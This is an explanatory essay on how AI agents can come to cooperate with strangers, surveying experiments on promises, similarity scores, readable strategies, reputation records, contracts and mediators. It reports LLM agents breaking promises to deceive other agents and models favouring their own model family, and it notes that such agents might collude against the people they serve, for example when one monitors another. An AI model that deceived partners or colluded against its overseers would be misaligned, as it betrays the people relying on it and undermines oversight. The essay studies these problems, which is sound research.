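Seyedin and colleagues gave each of five agents 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute to a common pool. They multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token an agent contributed returned only 0.32 tokens to that agent. They counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. In some versions, the agents could also send messages, or a manager could punish and reward them.

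Qwen Plus broke only 19 of its 143 explicit promises, such as a promise to pay in 15 tokens, but that rate of 13.3% was far higher than any other model's. If the same rate held in the land-register game, a listener who believed Qwen would gain 3 × 0.867 − 1 = 1.6 on average. The test was lenient, though, since a promise counted as kept even if the agent paid in slightly less than it had promised. When Seyedin and colleagues included vaguer promises, 33.5% of Qwen's promises were deceptive in groups that could send only public messages.

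Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time when it played without messages or a manager, and about 95% of the time when its groups could talk publicly. Only 0.9% of its promises were deceptive. Seyedin and colleagues describe Grok as defecting honestly, but the groups in which it mostly defected had no way to make promises. A listener could reasonably have believed what Grok said, but could not have assumed that it would cooperate when it had said nothing.

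Across the six models, public messages raised average cooperation from 59% to 92%, while private messages alone raised it only to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). These comparisons are rough because each condition had five trials, and because Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in another run of the same game without messages.

Agents also broke most of the private promises that could be traced in the versions with elections, where they offered each other rewards for votes. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could follow from start to finish, both sides kept only 18%. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. These deals were more complicated than a promise to send a file, but they were made out of sight of the rest of the group, as the property agents' conversation would be.

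## Similarity and readable decision rules as evidence

A defector can make a promise as easily as a cooperator, but it has less control over which agents it resembles. If both property firms run their agents on the same model with similar instructions, each agent can use its own reasoning as a clue to what the other will do. If the firms publish the rules their agents follow, each agent can read the other's rule instead of guessing.

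### When likeness makes cooperation pay

Let p now be the probability that the stranger makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. An agent that sends its half of the land register gets 2 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise, which averages 3p − 1. An agent that keeps its half gets 0 with probability p, because the stranger keeps too, and 3 otherwise, which averages 3(1 − p). Sending has the higher expected payoff when

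p > (b + c) / (2b),

which is 2/3 in this game. At p = 0.9, sending is worth 1.7 and keeping 0.3.

Keeping was the better choice in the earlier calculations because the stranger's chance of cooperating was the same whatever the agent did. Here that chance is p if the agent sends and 1 − p if the agent keeps. The difference, 2p − 1, plays the same role as assortment, r, so the condition for sending to be the better choice is again r × b > c.

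An agent has to know how often a stranger cooperates in the games where the agent itself cooperates. Their overall rate of past agreement can be high even when the stranger rarely cooperates in those games. For example, two agents that each defect 95% of the time, independently of each other, make the same choice in about 90% of games. Yet when one of them cooperates, the other still defects 95% of the time.

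### Whether one's own choice counts as evidence

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose an act for its effects. Sending one half of the register does not cause the stranger to send the other half. The two agents may well think alike, but that similarity existed before either began to decide, so neither agent's choice causes it. Whatever the stranger does, the agent earns 1 more by keeping its half than by sending it.

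According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that gives it reason to expect the best outcome. An agent that decides to send learns that a near-copy is probably deciding to send too. Two agents that reason this way get 2 each, while two causal reasoners get 0 each. A causal theorist can accept those figures and still say that each evidential agent lost 1 by sending, since its partner was going to send anyway.

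That answer is harder to give when the two agents are the same program with the same input. One calculation then produces both outputs, so it makes little sense for an agent to imagine its own output changing while the other's stays the same. Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation on similar grounds in the 1980s and called the idea superrationality. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* points out that many people have regarded it as a philosophical curiosity with little bearing on humans, whereas AI agents may literally use the same module to decide.

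Agents with different owners are seldom exact copies, though. They have different instructions and memories, and most language models generate text partly at random. An agent may also know its own inclinations before it acts. If both agents know they share the instruction "never give anything away first", then one agent's decision to send gives it little further evidence about the other.

Models take different sides in this dispute. The same paper cites tests Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favour the evidential view more.

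### Cooperating with similar rules

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of cooperation that doesn't depend on settling the dispute. The agents observe a single number that indicates how similar they are. Each agent has a rule that turns this number into a choice, and the number depends on both agents' rules.

Suppose both property firms adopt the rule "send if the difference between our rules is below 0.1, otherwise keep". The rules are identical, so the difference is 0 and both agents send. If one firm switches to a rule that always keeps, the difference rises to, say, 0.5, the other agent keeps as well, and the firm that switched gets 0 instead of 2. Neither firm gains by switching, so the two rules form an equilibrium. Here the switch causes the other agent to keep by changing the number it sees, so a causal decision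 theorist can accept every step of the argument.

Two agents that always keep also have a difference of 0, so similarity is reassuring only to an agent that would itself cooperate with a similar agent.

The number must also be sensitive to small changes. An agent that keeps its half one time in ten saves 0.1 on average. If the difference stayed below the cut-off, its partner would keep sending and the agent would gain by cheating. To deter this, the change in the number must reduce the partner's probability of sending by more than 3.3 percentage points, because each point is worth 0.03 to the agent.

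Earlier proposals required agents to read each other's source code or, for neural networks, the weights that determine their behaviour, which few companies would agree to. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single similarity score allows the same set of cooperative outcomes as full transparency, and showed experimentally that agents can learn to cooperate this way with simple machine-learning methods. Someone still has to produce a score that tracks the agents' actual decision rules.

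### How language models respond to a similarity score

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested what language models make of such a number. The prompt stated that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. It explained that this meant how alike the two agents reason when they face the same strategic problem. It added that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points, and that the other agent could see the same information. The researchers collected ten answers from each of nine models at each score:

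| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | None at 0%, then an abrupt switch to full cooperation |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | None at 0%, then a more gradual rise to full cooperation |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | None at 0%, full cooperation at 100% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | None at any score |
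| **GPT-4o** | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. In this version of the game, both players got 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector got 3 while its victim got 0. These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 point added to each, so by the formula above, the threshold is 75%.

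However, the models' written reasoning usually used a different calculation, which assumed that a partner that didn't reason as they did would defect. An agent that defects then expects to meet a defector for certain, so the threshold falls to c/b, which is 50% here and would be one in three for the land register. The thresholds from the two calculations differ more as the benefit grows. The researchers increased what a player received when the other cooperated by 3 points in one version and 7 in another. The earlier formula then gives thresholds of 60% and 56%, while c/b gives 20% and 11%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once scores reached 10% to 30%, which fits only the c/b thresholds.

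The assumption is reasonable for other language models, since most of them defect in a plain one-shot game. It would be a poor guide to a stranger that sometimes cooperates even when it isn't deciding the way the agent does, because the agent could gain by exploiting it.

The models also seem to have cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Another language model checked their reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, while Hofstadter-style arguments became more common as the similarity score rose, reaching up to 96% of cases. Concern for the joint payoff was mostly absent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, so it defected even at 100% similarity, as causal decision theory recommends. Similarity was much less effective at encouraging cooperation when three players shared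 a common pot.

### Scores that mean less than they seem to

The researchers next told five of the models which test the score came from. The tests covered moral dilemmas, personality, expert knowledge and decision theory, and two were random dice rolls and coin tosses. Which test it was made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score measured how well two sets of random results matched. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised that these scores were noise, but when the match was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

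Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but listed it as unavailable. Just mentioning similarity may encourage these models to cooperate, partly because it sounds friendly, much like describing a game as sharing between friends.

When the researchers computed real similarity scores from the models' answers, almost all lay between 62% and 99%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which the models' answers often differed. When the models received these scores, their average payoff was 1.02 with scores from the exam and 1.73 with scores from the moral dilemmas. Universal defection yields 1 and full cooperation yields 2.

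When the models judged their similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and explanations, the average payoff for the exam rose to 1.62. The partners had not changed. The increase in cooperation came from the models rating each other as far more alike than their answers were.

Outside the exam, GPT-5.4 mini's similarity scores with the other models were also at least 62%, yet it defected at every score. In the land-register game, a partner that sent because of such a score would have lost 1, while GPT-5.4 mini would have gained 3. The argument for cooperating with similar agents requires that both respond to similarity in the same way, and agreement on moral dilemmas evidently doesn't show whether they do.

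### The name of the model and what is inside it

An agent on a platform may know nothing about a counterpart except which model it runs on. If it cooperates more with copies of its own model, it could be responding to the shared identity or expecting a copy to choose as it does. Za and colleagues separated these explanations by telling models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices would match their own as with a copy whose choices would match, so what seemed to be self-recognition was an expectation that the other player would make the same choice.

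Names alone have a less predictable effect. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played a public goods game for 20 rounds.

Each player received 10 points a round. Each point contributed to the pot returned 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Half the time, the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent", and the other half it falsely identified the opponent by the model's own name.

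| Change in points contributed when the model believed it faced itself | Both told to pursue the common good | Both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | −2.8 | +2.6 |

One sentence in the paper describes a fall for the selfish pairs too, but its table and its remarks on other pairings suggest a rise. The likeness argument implies a rise for selfish agents, which have no other reason to contribute. The fall among the public-spirited pairs is harder to explain. Perhaps a model just told to be generous treats its copy as unlikely to have received the same instruction.

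Neither effect was robust. Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning. The differences for the selfish pairs then shrank to between −0.6 and +0.5 points. Part of the original effect may have come from repetition, since Sonnet's responses sometimes addressed the reminders and once included a complaint about the seventh in a row.

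Models can also be alike internally. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared the patterns of numbers with which models represent text, then had 276 pairs of models interact in eight games. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated significantly more, even after allowing for differences in size and performance, but they also produced less novel and less creative work. Similarity in the early layers, which process the text first, mattered most. According to the paper, this suggests that the models' shared grasp of words and meanings is a central factor. If so, similar models may cooperate well because they understand each other, rather than because they are similarly disposed to help. To measure this similarity, an agent would need access to a stranger's internal workings, which a platform would rarely provide.

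Some models treat members of their own family better even when there is no reason to expect a matching choice from the other model. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) put five recent models in seven work situations and measured whether they acted as though another model's welfare mattered. In one, an agent had just enough time on a shared computer to finish its jobs before a deadline when a second agent arrived. The second agent could do nothing unless the first gave up some of its places in the queue. In another, a manager could comfort a subagent after an abusive code review.

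Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own families, while Grok 4.3 showed less for other Groks. The gap between own family and others, averaged across the situations, reached 13 percentage points. When Claude dealt with another Claude, it acknowledged a bias in 10% of cases and denied one in 3%. In most cases it didn't mention the other's identity.

This favouritism looks different from the result of Za and colleagues. A manager that comforts a subagent isn't playing a game in which the subagent might make the same move, so a matching choice can't be the immediate reason for its kindness. Cassel and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest that models may identify with their own family, treat the label as a badge of group membership, or trust a model that reasons as they do. An assessor that knows of the bias can use it to predict how a Claude will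 treat another Claude, but a family name is easy to fake, and Grok shows the opposite bias. Agents that recognise each other may also cooperate against the interests of the people they serve, for example when one is supposed to monitor the other, though Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has yet established a link between favouritism and such collusion in current models.

### Programs that read each other

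An agent that can read the stranger's decision rule has no need to infer it from likeness. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. In the land-register game, a firm could submit this one:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
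    send
else:
    keep
```

If both firms submit this program, the texts match, both programs send, and each firm gets 2. If one firm submits anything else, the texts differ, the other firm's program keeps, and the firm that switched gets at most 0. Neither firm can gain by switching alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

The program is also brittle, because an extra space in one copy would make the texts differ. Two firms that had independently written equally cooperative programs would both keep. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes attempts to improve on it. Programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will reciprocate exist only in a specially built logical language. In an open tournament in 2013, where arbitrary programs received each other's code, the top three ignored that code and played at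 random.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each run starts another and the process never ends. A little randomness solves this. Suppose a program sends one time in ten without running its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after ten steps on average. It always ends with "send", which is copied back up the chain, so both programs send. Against a program that always keeps, this program sends only one time in ten. Whoever submitted the program that always keeps therefore averages 0.3, when they could have had 2 by submitting the same program as their opponent.

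### Players who might give themselves away

Reading a program requires complete access, but partial visibility can be enough. Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, consider a player who intends to cooperate and believes that if they switched to defection, the other player would notice with probability α and defect in response. Let β be the probability that the other player would otherwise cooperate.

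Cooperating is then worth βb − c on average. Switching to defection saves c, but the chance of receiving b falls from β to (1 − α)β. Cooperating is at least as good when

αβb ≥ c.

This is the assortment condition again, since αβ is how much the player's choice changes the other's chance of cooperating. In the land-register game, αβ must be at least 1/3. If the agent expects 80% of strangers to cooperate, it should cooperate only if it thinks a change of mind would be detected at least 42% of the time. If it expects fewer than a third of them to cooperate, it shouldn't cooperate even if detection is certain.

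Gauthier's translucent people reveal a general disposition, whereas Capraro and Halpern's condition concerns a single decision, which the other player must notice in time to respond. The condition depends only on what the player believes. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people in anonymous experiments cooperate partly because they carry over a belief from everyday life, where guilt often shows. Their model correctly predicts that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and the cost is smaller, although other theories predict that too.

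AI agents have no facial expressions to reveal their intentions, but a platform could make them translucent by showing each agent the other's private plan. GPT-5.2's written plans matched its orders in the diner's dilemma almost perfectly, so α might be high at first. α would probably fall once agents had a reason to write misleading plans.

### Strategies written in plain language

Glass replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary English. In each round of his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. The dictator's document can make this choice depend on the contents of the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and applies the dictator's strategy.

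Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. On his scale, sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Two players that each take one turn as dictator are therefore playing a donation game in which the recipient gains about five times what the donor gives up. These payoffs favor cooperators more than those in the land-register game.

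Nine strategies played every possible pairing, including against themselves. These five show the range:

| Strategy | Shares with | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Anyone that would share with it | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Cooperators that don't help exploiters | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | Anyone that would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 |
| **Generous** | Everyone | 48.1 |
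| **Selfish** | Nobody | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because every other strategy except Generous read its document and refused to share with it. Generous did badly because both Selfish and the coalition took from it. The coalition did so because it punishes any strategy that supports defectors. Chivalry then refused to share with the coalition for mistreating Generous.

Glass then let successful strategies become more common in a simulated population. When selection was strong, Selfish almost disappeared. About 80% of the starting mixtures ended with equal shares of Mirror, the coalition and another conditional cooperator, and Generous died out. In the rest, both Chivalry and Generous survived. So readable rules removed nearly all defectors, but whether the most generous agents survived depended on which strategies were common at the start.

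Glass gave the same 81 decisions to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which agreed with Opus's readings on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. A strategy loses five times as much when someone misreads it and wrongly refuses to share with it as when it shares once too often, so its owner has a strong reason to write a rule that others can easily understand.

Another reason Mirror placed first is how the language model applied the rules. When two Mirrors meet, each shares only if the other would, so the rule allows both to share or both to take. The language model shared, but nothing in the documents required it to.

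### The published rule must be the one that runs

In Glass's tournament, the language model applied each strategy's published text, so no player could publish Mirror and then take everything. On an ordinary platform, a property firm could publish "send if the other agent would send" but run an agent that always keeps. If the other firm believed the document, the dishonest firm would get 3 instead of 2. Every defector would publish the same rule, so other agents could not use it to distinguish cooperators from defectors.

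Similarity scores can also fail to reflect an agent's current decision rule. The equilibrium that Oesterheld and colleagues describe holds because changing the rule changes the score. But a score computed from last month's answers to moral dilemmas would stay the same if the agent's owner added "never release files" to its instructions this morning.

Publishing a language model's instructions helps only partly, even if the owner is honest, because the instructions are one part of the agent and can produce different choices on different runs. A short program is easier to check. Willis and colleagues had models turn their strategies into code. An owner could publish code like that and let a neutral operator run it.

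The operator would have to run exactly the submitted code and carry out its decision without letting the owner step in afterwards. For the land register, it would need to hold both halves until both programs had chosen. But an operator that both firms trusted with their files could swap them itself, and then neither firm would need to assess the other. Readable rules are more useful when an agent can't hand over its help in advance, as when it has to do an hour's work for another agent. But the operator must then also control the agent that does the work, or the owner can still stop the work halfway.

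## Reputation and records of past behaviour

An agent's owner can publish one rule and run another, but it can't as easily change what the agent has already done. If earlier partners report how the agent treated them, either property firm can check a stranger's record before sending its half of the register.

In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others. The reward for helping comes from a third agent that has heard about it. By contrast, tit for tat, a form of direct reciprocity, works only if the same two agents meet again.

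### How much agents must know about each other

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) worked out when this kind of cooperation can last. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and one player can give up c to give the other b. Each player starts with an image score of 0, which rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. A player's strategy is the lowest score another player can have and still receive its help. In one simulation, 100 players had about 2.5 encounters each per generation, b was ten times c, and players that earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player helped those with a score of 0 or above and refused the rest.

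Nowak and Sigmund then simplified the model so that they could solve it. A player's score now reflects only its last decision as a donor, and there are just two strategies. Defectors never help. Discriminators help players with a good score, refuse those with a bad one, and give the benefit of the doubt to players they know nothing about. If a discriminator knows the score of a fraction q of the population, cooperation can last only if

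q > c/b.

In the land-register game, then, an agent must know the record of more than one stranger in three.

This is the accuracy condition, 1 − e/a > c/b, in another form. A discriminator accepts every cooperator, because a cooperator's record is either good or unknown, so a = 1. It accepts a defector only when it doesn't know the record, so e = 1 − q. The condition then becomes q > c/b. The payoffs for indirect reciprocity in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* lead to the same result. Among discriminators, a discriminator gets b − c and a defector gets (1 − q)b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the discriminator gets 2, which is less than the defector's 2.4 at q = 0.2 but more than its 1.5 at q = 0.5.

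The earlier formula for the share of cooperators needed also applies here. That share is half the population when q is 0.5 and one in eight when q is 0.8.

These figures apply when a defector already has a bad record on arrival. In Nowak and Sigmund's model everybody starts with a clean record, so defectors profit until someone sees them refuse to help. The average number of rounds must therefore exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), even if almost everyone is a discriminator. With b = 3 and c = 1, that means more than 2 rounds if agents know every record, more than 5 if they know half, and more than 11 if they know 40%.

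As a group grows, it gets harder to know enough of the other members' records. When about ten random onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. An online platform can show every completed deal to everyone, not just to a few onlookers.

A platform would still face another problem that Nowak and Sigmund found. Once the defectors have gone, players that help everybody do as well as discriminators, and their numbers can grow by chance. When too few discriminators remain, defectors come back. Agents that help everybody therefore do some harm to a system of records, even though each has a perfect score.

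### Judging a refusal

An image score counts refusals regardless of whom the player refused. Suppose agent A declines to help a known defector. A's score falls, so agent B declines to help A, and B's score falls too. Both now look like defectors, even though they did what a discriminator should do. As Nowak and Sigmund point out, a discriminator lowers its own score by punishing low scorers. An agent trying only to maximise its score would do better to help the defector.

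Richer rules avoid this by taking the recipient's standing into account when assessing an action. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* distinguishes a social norm's assessment rule, which determines how an action affects a reputation, from its action rule, which prescribes whom to help.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compared four such rules in a simulated population of 100. All four rate helping a good recipient as good and refusing a good recipient as bad. They differ in how they treat dealings with a bad recipient:

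| Assessment rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | 51% |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Good | 75% |
| **Stern judging** | Bad | Good | 96% |
| **Shunning** | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Shunning does worst because a player that meets someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whatever it does, so bad reputations spread. Under stern judging, a player can always earn a good reputation by helping those with a good reputation and refusing to help those with a bad one, which keeps help away from defectors. The figures come from a model in which the benefit of help is five times its cost, players occasionally make mistakes, and all players agree on each player's reputation.

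That last assumption matters because stern judging can spread disagreements. If two observers disagree about whether the recipient was good, they will reach opposite verdicts on the donor, and then disagree about whoever deals with the donor next. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so a disagreement about the recipient doesn't affect how observers judge the donor.

### How 21 language models judge

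An agent that reads a record needs a rule for assessing it, and a language model already has one, whether or not anybody chose it. Pires and colleagues looked for these rules in 21 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 2. They wrote 43,200 short scenes in which one person (the donor) helps or refuses to help another (the recipient), for example with money or food. Each prompt gave the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient and asked whether the donor was now good or bad.

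The models agreed closely when the recipient was good. Apart from the old Llama 2 7B, they generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing, though GPT-4o did not always disapprove of a refusal.

Most models rated helping a recipient with a bad reputation as good, but their ratings of refusing to help one varied, which put them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards shunning. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. In most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing, so they were more likely to rate a justified refusal as acceptable.

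Pires and colleagues then ran the simulation with everyone in the population using the same model's rule. When everyone held the same opinions, most of the models' rules produced cooperation between 50% and 75%, and Llama 3.3 70B's produced the most. When each person formed a separate opinion, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation, but much of it remained when opinions were private.

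The simulation is about people who take a model's advice and whose only options are to help everyone, no one or those with a good reputation. It still points to a difficulty for AI agents. A platform may publish a single record, but if each agent uses its own model to interpret it, the agents will reach different verdicts on the same refusal to help. Reputations are then private even though the facts are public, and the most sophisticated rule did worst under those conditions. A platform could avoid this by publishing a verdict with the facts and stating the rule behind it.

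Instructions don't reliably fix the problem. Telling the tested models that their goal was to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring. Image scoring helps when opinions are private, but simple standing supports more cooperation when everybody shares one verdict. The models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and more strongly with the situation described. Two agents that behaved the same way could therefore get different reputations because of how someone worded the report.

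### What agents do with a record

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), an extended abstract from the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, reports the first well-known test of whether language-model agents can build cooperation on records of past behaviour. The test used three models from 2024. Societies of 12 agents played a donation game for 12 rounds, and each agent began with 10 units. A donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. Before choosing, the donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor and to whom, how much that earlier partner had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

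The richer half of the agents then survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times with each model.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew more cooperative over the generations, those of GPT-4o grew less so, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Giving makes a donor poorer, so generous agents can only finish in the richer half if others give more to them. They did so in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run, which suggests that the Claude agents were rewarding generosity. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only Claude's societies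 benefited.

Results varied a lot between runs of Claude and Gemini, and five runs is a small sample. Every society also consisted of a single model, so the agents were dealing with copies of themselves. This similarity may have caused some of the cooperation that seems to come from the records.

Tewolde and colleagues have since tested records with a mix of newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents changed partners every round, had an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, and saw what happened in their partner's last three rounds. They scored 0.321 on CoopEval's scale, where 1 is full cooperation, compared with 0.072 when agents met only once and 0.587 when they kept the same partner.

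A second version also traced each partner's partners, and their partners in turn. An agent needs this kind of information to tell a justified refusal from exploitation, yet this version scored 0.227. The extra history didn't help, though it may not have done any harm either, because the margins of error of the two scores overlap widely.

The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They were worse at rewarding cooperation, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet. They never cited reciprocity in their written reasoning. A selfish agent has little reason to build a good record if that record brings it no more help than having none.

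The two experiments are hard to compare directly because CoopEval mixed models and used several games. Tewolde and colleagues also could not apply their simulated selection to reputation as they did to the other arrangements. These results don't show whether Claude's early success would last among strangers running other models.

### When a longer record makes things worse

In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues found that agents with records cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from none to 80, in much longer games. Seven open models played copies of themselves in four games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each round.

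Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell most for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 92.1% with two rounds of history to 20.6% with 80. But five of the seven models cooperated almost all the time in that game, however long the history was, and most of the declines occurred in the other three games.

A longer record can make a cooperative agent look less trustworthy, partly because it is more likely to include a mistake. An agent that defects by mistake once in a hundred moves has a 2% chance of having done so in its last two moves, but a 55% chance of having done so at least once in its last 80. A reader that rejects any agent with a defection on its record will therefore reject over half of these agents when it sees 80 moves, although they are no less cooperative than before.

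Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the history or its content was reducing cooperation. In a trust game with 80 visible rounds, they replaced 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the models were reacting to the content. Reasoning in writing before answering often lowered cooperation, perhaps because the models used it to list past defections. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first.

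Training can also change how a small model responds to the same history. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rose after training from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game. But almost all the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the history, which would be a flaw in an agent meant to turn defectors away.

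All these histories covered dealings with the same partners, not a stranger's dealings with others, so they are only indirect evidence about reputation, but they fit the CoopEval results. A platform would probably do better to give agents a short summary, such as a cooperation rate that leaves out justified refusals, than a full transcript.

### Mediators and contracts

CoopEval also tested two arrangements that leave much less to an agent's judgement of the stranger. Its four games were the prisoner's dilemma; a public goods game for three; a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return; and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name a price and the one that undercuts the other gains at its expense. These are the average scores across all four:

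| Arrangement | Score with equal numbers of each model | Score after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Records, with partners' partners** | 0.227 | Not available |
| **Records, partner only** | 0.321 | Not available |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

A contract can change the payoffs so that an agent no longer needs to know how likely a stranger is to cooperate. Suppose the two property firms agree that an agent which receives the other's half and keeps its own must pay 2 in compensation. If the other agent sends its half, keeping now leaves an agent with 3 − 2 = 1, while sending leaves it with 2. If the other agent keeps its half, sending now leaves an agent with −1 + 2 = 1, while keeping leaves it with 0. Sending is better by 1 in both cases, and it remains better with any compensation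 above 1.

A mediator is a third party that acts for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan they can read in advance. Here the plan could be to send both halves if both agents delegate, and to keep the delegator's half if only one does. An agent that delegates gets 2 if the stranger delegates too. If the stranger acts for itself, the delegator gets what it would have got by keeping its half, so delegating never leaves it worse off.

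Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these arrangements, though repetition and reputation require enough expected future rounds. Universal defection usually remains an equilibrium too, so agents still have to reach the cooperative one. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation make this easier because an agent can see what has changed and what to do about it. With records, it has to work out what the history predicts and how to respond. In line with this, 58% of the models' written reasoning in the reputation games mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies.

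Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, all voted, and the winning proposal applied. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts before selection.

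Contracts did not divide the gains evenly, so an agent using one still has to judge its terms, even if it no longer has to judge its counterpart. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so some of its gain came at the others' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

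Someone must also enforce the payment, and money can't make up for some losses. Where nobody can enforce a contract or run a mediator, agents have to rely on records. Reputation may also work better than its low scores suggest. Tewolde points out that the agents saw histories without any agreed norm for interpreting them, and the 21-model study shows how differently models interpret a refusal when they aren't given one. A fairer test would have all agents share one assessment rule.

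### When the record and the agent come apart

In the cases discussed so far, every record has been accurate and has belonged to one lasting agent. Both conditions are hard to guarantee with software agents. An agent may also build a good record in order to later betray those who trust it.

Changing names is the easiest way to escape a bad record. Nowak and Sigmund found that discriminators do best when they trust players they know nothing about, but their players could not change names. If defectors can, they never have to show a bad record, so e rises to 1 and cooperation fails. Distrusting all newcomers would prevent this, but it would also shut out the honest ones.

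A charge for each new name is a compromise. Suppose discriminators help newcomers, and each new name an agent takes lowers its payoff by f. A defector that changes its name after every exchange gets 3 − f each time, while a cooperator loses f once and then gets 2 each time. Over many exchanges, cooperating and keeping the name is better if f is above 1. Honest newcomers face the charge too, which might mean helping a few times before anyone helps them.

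Copies cause a related problem. A firm could run 50 copies of its agent under 50 names and let each defect once before its record is spoiled, for a total gain of 150. It makes more sense to merge the records of agents that have the same owner than those of all agents that run on the same model. Merging by model would be unfair, since owners' instructions affect cooperation more than the choice of model does.

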